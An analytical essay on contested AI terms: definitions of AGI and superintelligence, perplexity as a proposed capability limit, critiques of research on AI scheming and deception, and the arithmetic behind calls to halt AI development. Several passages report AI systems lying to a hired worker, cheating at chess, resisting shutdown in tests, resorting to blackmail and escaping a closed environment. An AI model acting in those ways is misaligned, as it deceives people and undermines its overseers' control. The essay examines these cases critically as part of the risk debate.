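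The standard Hendrycks and colleagues set is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything they test, which few people with degrees have done. A deaf professor could not get full marks for hearing, though nobody would deny that she has general intelligence.

The paper's many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who is prominent among those worried about AI, and Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models can reason. People who fear AI can cite the 30 points gained between the two models, while people who doubt it can cite the 43 still missing. By co-authoring a fixed standard, Marcus also did much of what Gilestro asks of critics, which is to say in advance what a machine would have to do.

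Other academics think existing AI systems already qualify as AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" such systems exist. Chen and colleagues complain of sceptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", much as Gilestro complains about the mimicry trap.

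The meaning of "human-level intelligence" depends on which human is the standard. No single person can do almost everything that people can do, since a good surgeon probably can't also compose a symphony and read Finnish. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, so they must mean a standard that ordinary individuals meet. That standard is reasonable, but a reader who sees the phrase in a headline may imagine a machine that could replace any employee.

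A commenter on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, rejected the definition, arguing that a huge table listing a good response to every possible input could in principle do any task, yet nobody would call a table intelligent. The point is sound, but nobody could build the table. Even for 20-word messages in a language of 1,000 words, it would need 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the earth. Performance can still be good evidence of intelligence, even though it may not be what intelligence consists of.

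### The same machine under each definition

The three definitions disagree about quite simple cases.

| Case | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that excels at mental work but stores no new memories | Depends how you count work | No | Probably |
| Specialised robots that together do most jobs, though none could pass a school exam | Yes | No | No |
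| A program with the abilities of one well-educated adult and no professional skills | No | Yes | Yes |

The robots qualify under the charter because it refers to "systems" in the plural and sets conditions only on their work. The program in the last row doesn't qualify, because accountants and nurses would outperform it in their own jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this result. They say they are defining human-level AI, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that make human labour obsolete.

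GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may be an example of the first row. It is more capable than the models that satisfied Chen and colleagues in February, so they should count it as generally intelligent. As of August, Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. If GPT-6.2 got full marks for nine abilities and, like GPT-5, none for storing long-term memories, it would score 90 and would not be AGI by their definition. Under the charter, the answer would depend on how much weight you gave to physical work such as plumbing and nursing. People could agree on every fact about GPT-6.2 and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, like Stevenson's two men who agree about what a law does but dispute whether it is just.

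In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI, on any definition, would not be "an actionable event". They suggest that if AGI were so momentous, it should be obvious when somebody had built it. This argument helps their side of the debate because it undercuts attempts to use an announcement to demand emergency measures. They are right about the label, since a government would be foolish to change its policy just because someone had reclassified a model. But some thresholds could still matter. Hendrycks and colleagues also define "Recursive AI", which could do all the research needed to build much better AI without human help. A government might well want to act if such a system arrived, whatever people called it.

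An announcement can also spread without the definition it relied on. *The Bridge to AGI* describes an interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." Almost at once he added that many people try such a thing for a few months and then it "kind of dies away". People who saw only the first remark could not tell that Fridman had chosen the definition or that Huang had qualified his answer.

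### What depends on the word

Until recently, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave OpenAI's board the right to declare that it had achieved AGI and so end Microsoft's rights to its technology. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft from a demanding one. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that the two companies had considered defining AGI as AI that could make $100 billion in profit, and point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also make billions. In April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032, which doesn't measure intelligence but avoids disputes over whether AGI has been achieved.

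OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that this mission gives OpenAI a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests before those of investors. If so, narrowing the definition of "AGI" may also narrow that duty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "not a super-useful term", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that his new principles for the company give AGI less weight than the charter did. Altman may be right about the term, but a company shouldn't be able to escape a promise because it no longer finds one of the terms useful.

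All of these definitions are stated openly. Hendrycks and colleagues defend theirs in detail, and Chen and colleagues argue for theirs, so both meet Aberdein's rule that a speaker must disclose a new definition and give reasons for it. OpenAI's charter doesn't argue for its definition, and the company weakened that definition by using another one.

### "Personal" and "humanist" superintelligence

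Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence far outperforms people at virtually everything but need not be kind or obedient. Partly because of his book, the word now sounds alarming as well as impressive. In 2025 two companies added friendly adjectives to it. Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" to help people pursue their own goals. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, announced a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and stay within limits, with medicine as one of its main uses.

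Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence" can be read in two ways. "Personal" could work like "pet" in "pet tiger", which describes a real tiger that can still kill its owner. The machine would then greatly outperform its owner at almost everything, including persuasion and planning, and "personal" would specify who owns it but not how the owner would control it. Or "personal" could work like "toy" in "toy tiger", which describes something that isn't a tiger. The machine would then be a very good assistant that Meta describes with a more exciting word. The ambiguity benefits a company if investors assume the first meaning and customers assume the second.

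Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" is a persuasive definition, because it changes what the noun describes but keeps its prestige, while the adjective makes it sound less alarming. A system that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor but can't negotiate a contract or run a laboratory could be an excellent example of what Microsoft wants to build, but it would no more be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense than a chess program is. Suleyman was open about the limits and defended them as a way to keep people in control. He had less reason to call the result superintelligence, since "specialised medical AI" would have described it better. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is harder to defend, because helping people pursue their goals is a purpose, not a level of capability.

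### Measuring how far AI exceeds people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used "superintelligence" without an adjective when they proposed limits on it in November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to pass each threshold only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first threshold should be or who would check that companies respected it.

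Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a file one fragment at a time. It gives the correct next fragment a probability of 1/2 and the correct one after that a probability of 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16, the same as if it had given each fragment 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, meaning it was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here and is lower for better models.

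Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict an enormous amount of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.7.

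These figures rank OpenAI's models against one another but don't include a human score. A programmer who had to assign a probability to every fragment of an unfamiliar file would probably do worse than GPT-3.5, which nobody calls superintelligent. So perplexity alone can't show how far AI exceeds people. That requires finding out what a model with a given loss can do and comparing it with what people can do. A model's abilities are also hard to know in advance. Yudkowsky remarks in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

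Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, which he co-founded. He published the company's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. It does not cover reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Developers can also change the number by altering how they train or test a model. And if companies agreed to limit only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

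Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable because OpenAI trained it to reason through problems step by step. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. The index is Anthropic's, so a critic might dispute the exact scores, but Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph alone. That graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have made nearly all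 its progress in those years without breaking the agreement.

Comparing companies is even harder. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies and combining several measures, including general capability and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

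Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, and by Kaplan's account he proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, so it would be unfair to accuse him of redefining intelligence as prediction. Altman and Brockman's use of "model IQ" for perplexity is more misleading. An IQ score measures how a person compares with other people, and many listeners will assume that a model's "IQ" does the same. The phrase gives perplexity the authority of a familiar test, although perplexity lacks the comparison that makes an IQ score informative.

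### What the chimpanzees signed

Safety researchers use "scheming" to mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers have often used the word without enough evidence. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and ask for stricter methods because they take those risks seriously.

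They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people concluded that she could combine words creatively. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded what his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence was sixteen signs long and only asked for an orange.

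Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of AI. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had lied to a worker it was trying to hire online. The story spread widely, but people who repeated it usually left out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and browsed it for the model. In another study, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess. Their definition of cheating included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might also have been playing badly.

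Many studies also lack a good comparison. Researchers may tell a model to finish a task no matter what, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would be frightened if it wavered, although it would be handling conflicting instructions in much the same way. The example is a fair warning about the dramatic stories researchers write for their tests. It is less reassuring about the models themselves, because one that handles conflicting instructions badly could do great harm in a power station, even if it would do little in a restaurant.

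Summerfield and colleagues hold that a system deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A chatbot that repeats a popular myth may therefore be wrong without deceiving anybody. They also object to saying that models "understand that they are scheming" or are "willing" to do harm. A language model can play many parts, and playing a schemer doesn't show how it would otherwise behave, just as playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show how an actor behaves at home.

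### Defining deception by its effects

Other researchers leave intentions out of the definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception as behaviour that produces false beliefs in others and leads to outcomes that suit the system's objectives, "regardless of mental-state analogues". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defends a behavioural definition on the grounds that researchers can test whether a system meets it without making claims about its mind. The case for this approach is strongest when the aim is to prevent harm, since a pensioner who believes a program's false statement can lose her savings whether or not the program had intentions.

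Biologists take a similar approach to animals. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp deceives birds, whatever its mental state, and we can tell that it benefits because birds leave it alone. Language models are harder to judge because there is no agreement on what counts as a benefit to them. The survey's definition refers to "the system's objectives", so anyone who applies it has to decide what those are, and may reintroduce the assumptions about goals that the definition was meant to avoid.

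Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how judging a system only by its output can mislead. He imagines a system that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it says it will trade illegally on inside information, and the second whether it says it will admit this to its user. A quarter of the time, it says it will make the trade and won't admit it. A researcher who classified systems only by their output would call it deceitful in those cases, although nothing in the system favours concealment.

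Shkolnikov compares two kinds of falsehood to distinguish a model that says false things at random from one that misleads for advantage. A model might deny a trade it made, which protects its profits, or confess to a trade it didn't make, which gains it nothing. If it favours falsehoods only when they benefit it, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone affects what it says. In experiments with two families of openly available models, he found that some behaviour that looked deceptive lacked the mechanism researchers might assume. He also found direct evidence that what the other party knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

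Shkolnikov adds that even this would not show that the model had come up with the deception itself, since a person may read out a misleading script that somebody else wrote. The listener is deceived either way, but we need to know where the deception came from to stop it. The user can change their instructions if those were the source, but if the model learned the deception in training, it may use it in other tasks too.

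A behavioural definition is therefore enough to identify danger, but not to explain it or predict where it will appear next. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got out of its closed environment. The company didn't have to decide whether the agent had schemed before pausing the work. But anyone who claims that such agents have secret plans of their own needs the kind of evidence that Summerfield and Shkolnikov ask for.

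The survey openly redefines "deception", and has a good reason to. "Scheming" is harder to justify on behavioural grounds alone, because its definition refers to strategy and goals, and because the word makes almost everyone think of a villain. Summerfield and colleagues expect some researchers to reply that they are worried only about future systems, and answer that the published papers are about present ones. A researcher who gave that reply but kept claiming that today's models scheme would be making a motte-and-bailey move, though Summerfield and colleagues don't name anyone who did.

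They also offer the reassurance that if a model is merely following instructions, its behaviour is considerably less worrying and should not be called scheming. They are right that "scheming" is the wrong word, but people casually tell one another to get things done at any cost, and a machine that took them literally could do serious damage without disobeying.

### "Doomer"

People who worry about AI risk are often called "doomers". Stevenson would class this as a persuasive quasi-definition, because the word adds scorn without changing the description. In jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the author recalls avoiding "AI doomers" during two years in San Francisco, calls people who expect AGI "believers", and describes friends who came to agree with them as "converting". The religious words make a prediction sound like a matter of faith, but they aren't evidence that it is false.

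The word "doomer" doesn't always describe the same view. It could be applied both to Häggström, who puts the risk from AI at around 10 per cent over a century, and to someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. People who hear only the label will probably picture the second view. Those who use the word as an insult seldom define it or defend the scorn it conveys. They could express the same descriptive meaning without the scorn by saying "people who think AI may cause human extinction".

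## How strong a claim each camp's policies need

People who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent can support the same policy as people who think extinction almost certain. If the policy makes sense at 10 per cent, its supporters don't need the stronger claim. But if it makes sense only when extinction is nearly certain, anyone who defends it by pointing to a 10 per cent risk is using a motte to support a bailey. Sceptics' policies also need claims of different strengths. Some sceptics want governments to pay more attention to present harms, while others want them to ignore extinction altogether, which requires a stronger claim.

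### Three public demands

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement does not give a probability or propose a particular law. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble explained that the aim was to open up discussion of the most severe risks. Someone who put the risk at one in 200 could honestly sign it, because even a small chance of extinction deserves some attention. But nobody can cite it as expert support for a ban, since some of the signatories were running the companies that a ban would stop.

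The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, demands much more. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

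This second statement doesn't claim that extinction is likely either. Its preamble mentions people losing their economic value, their freedom and their control over events before it gets to "even potential human extinction", so a person could sign it for fear of mass unemployment. It puts the burden of proof on developers. The longer the ban would last, the stronger the claim its supporters would need. If scientists reached a consensus in five years, the world would lose five years of benefits, but if they never reached one, the ban would be permanent in practice.

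Yudkowsky and Soares make by far the strongest claim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for international action to stop anybody from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings, and some research on better algorithms would become illegal. Scher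 and colleagues admit that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead and that governments might abuse their new powers.

Their argument for the treaty needs a much weaker claim than the book's title. They quote the book's prediction, then ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent, and answer that even this is unacceptable. They argue that success in alignment is "far from guaranteed" and that this is enough to motivate the policy, without trying to prove that alignment will fail.

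MIRI can argue that a lower risk would also justify the treaty without retreating from its higher estimate. A lawyer may similarly argue that her client was in another town on the night of the fight, and that even if he was there, he acted in self-defence. The second argument doesn't withdraw the alibi. But it would be dishonest to win on self-defence and then tell the newspapers that the jury had believed the alibi. MIRI would presumably be content with a government that put the risk at 10 per cent and signed the treaty, which is one sign that it isn't using the modest claim only as a fallback.

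The 10 per cent figure has some support, but less than it may seem to. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, so most gave a lower figure. Respondents also had to assume that AI would come to outperform people at every task, and an outcome can be extremely bad without killing everyone.

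### When a small risk is enough

Whether a 10 per cent risk justifies a halt depends on what the halt would achieve and what it would cost. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the policy, *r* the share of that chance that the policy removes, *L* the number of lives at stake and *C* the cost of the policy, also counted in lives. The policy is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or in other words if *p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

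Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8 billion lives are at stake and *p* is the probability of losing them. A worldwide halt would remove half the risk but cause 50 million deaths, mostly among people waiting for medicines that better AI would have helped to discover. The halt is worthwhile if *p* is above 50 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion), or 1.25 per cent. A mild rule, such as compulsory safety tests by outsiders, would remove a tenth of the risk and cause 1 million deaths. It is worthwhile if *p* is above 1 million ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or 0.125 per cent.

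| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the halt, after its cost | Expected lives saved by the mild rule, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | −50 million | −1 million |
| 0.5% | −30 million | 3 million |
| 1.4% | 6 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 350 million | 79 million |
| 95% | 3,750 million | 759 million |

If *p* is 1.4 per cent, the halt is better than doing nothing, but the mild rule is better still. A government that can choose only one should prefer the halt only when *p* is above about 1.5 per cent. So a campaigner who shows that a halt beats doing nothing hasn't shown that it beats the mild rule.

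Raising the estimated chance of doom from 10 per cent to 95 per cent makes the halt look far more urgent but doesn't change the decision. On these figures, a supporter who believes doom is nearly certain can fall back on 10 per cent when somebody objects and still have a good argument for the halt.

MIRI, as Raemon noted, openly accepts the risk of war. Suppose that enforcing the halt brings a one-in-five chance of a war that kills 2 billion people. That adds 400 million expected deaths, so *p* must now be above 11.25 per cent to justify the halt. Somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent should then oppose the halt, and its supporters would have to claim a higher risk.

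The policy may also remove less of the risk than its supporters hope. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If such a pause removed a hundredth of the risk and caused 20 million deaths, *p* would have to be above 25 per cent to justify it. In debates about a halt, people often argue about *p* when they may disagree about whether the halt would work.

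Retreating from a strong claim to a modest one therefore weakens the case for a policy when only the strong claim would justify it. If the modest claim is also enough, the speaker has given up nothing that the policy needs.

### Objections to such sums

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*. Well-informed people give figures from far below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, so anyone can pick one that gives the answer they want. A threshold helps a little, because it is easier to judge whether a risk is above 1 per cent than to say exactly what it is, but it doesn't help much if *r* and *C* are guesses too.

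The result also depends heavily on whose lives count. If *L* includes 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, the halt becomes worthwhile at a chance of one in 100 million. Even a very unlikely catastrophe could then justify an enormous sacrifice. At such tiny probabilities, nobody can tell whether a policy makes the catastrophe more or less likely, since a ban might drive the research into secret laboratories that take fewer precautions. The example avoids the worst of this problem by counting only people alive today, though some philosophers would say this leaves out most of what matters.

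Measuring policies only in lives leaves out other harms. A treaty that lets inspectors monitor computers and governments forbid research would reduce people's freedom even if it killed nobody. A calculation showing that the treaty saves lives on balance won't persuade someone who thinks governments have no right to forbid such research.

The formula also treats the decision as one that governments make once, but they could wait and learn more about the risk before deciding on a halt. Scher and colleagues answer that a treaty will be harder to enforce once the chips have spread and better algorithms need fewer of them. They add that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is fair for *p* and *L*, but engineers have a good idea of how well a reactor's safety systems work and what they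 cost, while nobody has tried to halt a technology on this scale.

### "Could be dangerous" and "doom is likely"

Critics on LessWrong have accused the worried camp of defending the claim that doom is likely by retreating to the weaker claim that advanced AI could be dangerous. One critic accepts the weaker claim but says it needs hardly any evidence, since contact with aliens or large-scale human cloning could be dangerous too. The critic adds that people who think doom is likely often say technical arguments support their view. If their belief doesn't depend on those arguments, it is a mistake to debate them as if it did.

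Someone replied that a person who hears of an approaching flood doesn't need to understand hydrodynamics and wants to know only which direction the water is coming from and whether his house is on high ground. That is a good defence of people who never relied on technical arguments, but not of anyone who relied on them and called them inessential only after a critic had found a mistake. The critic names nobody who did this, so the charge fails for the same reason as the one against Alexander's singularity forecasters.

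By the threshold calculation, a supporter of the halt in the example has to show that the risk is at least a percent or two. Showing that AI "could be dangerous" isn't enough, because that is true even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and at that level neither the halt nor the mild rule is worthwhile. Neither policy needs a claim as strong as "doom is likely."

Yudkowsky and Soares made their strong claim the title of their book, so nobody can accuse them of hiding it. Someone who openly asserts a bailey and keeps defending it may be wrong, but isn't retreating to a motte. In the best-known attack on the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain instead that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and that no observation could prove them wrong. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that people tell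 them their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange preferences that its makers can't predict, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. In an online appendix, they list cases they think fit this theory, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are bad but distinctly human, since Hitler was a human being. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that some models have also shown an obsession with spirals that people struggle to explain. S.K. adds that even an AI with human drives would not be reassuring, because aligning it might be as hard as stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis.

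A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point, that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, only different from ours. Another replied that this may be a better argument, but it is no longer the book's. Both are right, because the worry can be justified even if the book's argument fails, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't take credit for an argument they didn't make.

Barnett and colleagues also ask why, if the theory is true, the millions of people who use AI every day hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The critics compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits is planning to poison the office. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model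 that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying.

S.K.'s reply explains why there is so little evidence of murderous plans, but if good behaviour by today's models is almost no evidence about superintelligence, people have less evidence overall, and near-certainty becomes harder to justify. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another reply to the essay, takes a sensible position. It grants that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable, and its author is wary of assigning high probabilities to doom but still takes the risk seriously. The objection also applies to optimists, since nobody has tested the prediction that a superintelligence would be safe.

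The two sides disagree most usefully about whether engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must align an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between these two kinds of AI. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it can't conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through many such stages, and they note that OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that early humans were smarter than other animals for a long time before a further jump in intelligence suddenly let them dominate. Gradual progress will help engineers only if the faults they find in weaker systems resemble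 those that matter in stronger ones.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is a poor basis for public policy. That follows for policies that are justified only if extinction is nearly certain. But Scher and colleagues base their case for the treaty on a 10 per cent risk, and a failure to prove a 95 per cent risk doesn't show that the risk is below 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent. To reject the treaty, the critics would need to argue that the risk is very small, that the treaty wouldn't work or that its drawbacks would be too great.

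### What sceptics need to show

Sceptics often make two modest claims: that present harms deserve attention and that the evidence for extinction is thin. The first supports laws against deepfakes or biased hiring software, and people can accept it whatever they think about superintelligence. The second is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom. Neither supports the strong claim that governments should ignore the risk of extinction. To support that claim, a sceptic has to show that *p* is too low to justify even a mild rule, that no rule would reduce it, or that thinking about it does serious harm. Thin evidence leaves a risk uncertain but doesn't make it small. A doctor who has only felt a lump has thin evidence of cancer, so orders a biopsy.

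Some sceptics do assert the strong claim. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues put the chance that a single person or AI would become more powerful than everyone else combined in the next ten years at less than 0.001 per cent, though the commenter called this figure a guess. If the chance of catastrophe is that low, both policies in the example fail. The commenter also offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI or their supposed implications. Because a pessimist could not collect winnings after a catastrophe, the commenter discussed paying an opponent $1,000 immediately and getting back twice as much, adjusted for stock market growth, if the world still existed at the end of 2034.

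More often, sceptics argue that talk of extinction is a distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. In 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies met and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a better method than this, drawing attention away from present harms by warning of future ones. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril,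 she later pushed to weaken the Act.

These events show that the warnings can be useful to companies, which is a good reason not to let executives decide which risks governments discuss. They don't show that the warnings weakened the Act. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. A risk can also be real even if companies exaggerate it for profit. And the theory fits the 2023 sentence much better than the 2025 statement, since a company has little to gain from a ban on the product it hopes to build.

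Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in general form:

1. Talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, directs companies' public statements towards the future and leads politicians to make laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
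3. So talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI does today.

One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, so this camp has a stake in the answer too. They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. A few examples can't settle the matter, though, and Kayser-Bril's account of the AI Act supports the premise.

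Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of extinction may distract somewhat, because a regulator who spends time on one problem has less for another. In this weak sense, every subject distracts from others. To conclude that people should stop talking about extinction, a sceptic has to establish the stronger claim that the subject gets more attention than it deserves, which depends partly on how large the risk is. A sceptic who defends the weak claim when questioned and then goes back to demanding silence is making a motte-and-bailey move.

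Swoboda and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in what they call the argument from human frailty. The argument is that AI can cause extinction only through human carelessness, ignorance or malice, so people should work on those failings and needn't devote many resources to studying machines that take over. If "frailty" covers every mistake anyone could make, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do. If it covers only obvious failings, the premise is doubtful, because several careful researchers might each publish harmless results that become dangerous when somebody combines them. The premise has the structure of Shackel's Troll's Truism, although Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from many sources and don't accuse any one person of exploiting the ambiguity.

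Other sceptics say that people will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous machine. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think that chances to intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence are worth much more than later ones, because a machine that plans and persuades better than people could get round later obstacles. If they are right, Pinker's best reason for not worrying is that people can choose not to build the machine, which is the policy that the signatories of the 2025 statement demand.

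Both camps are also careless about which kind of risk they mean. Swoboda and colleagues find that some critics use "existential", "long-term" and "doomsday" risks interchangeably, and that Bengio does the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential". The difference matters when deciding whether a halt is justified. If "catastrophe" means a disaster that kills 10 million people, a halt that causes 50 million deaths can't be worthwhile even if the disaster is certain.

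### How much of the dispute is about words

If the two camps mainly used words differently, they could settle most of their dispute by agreeing on definitions. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many of the best-known people on both sides, to find the sources of disagreement. They divided the premises of an argument into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgements and definitions.

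Language models did the reading, because the podcast has nearly 500 long episodes. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke it into premises and conclusions, and a third compared their work and made the final choice. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the conflicting premises and which of those conflicts were roots, meaning that they didn't depend on any other conflict.

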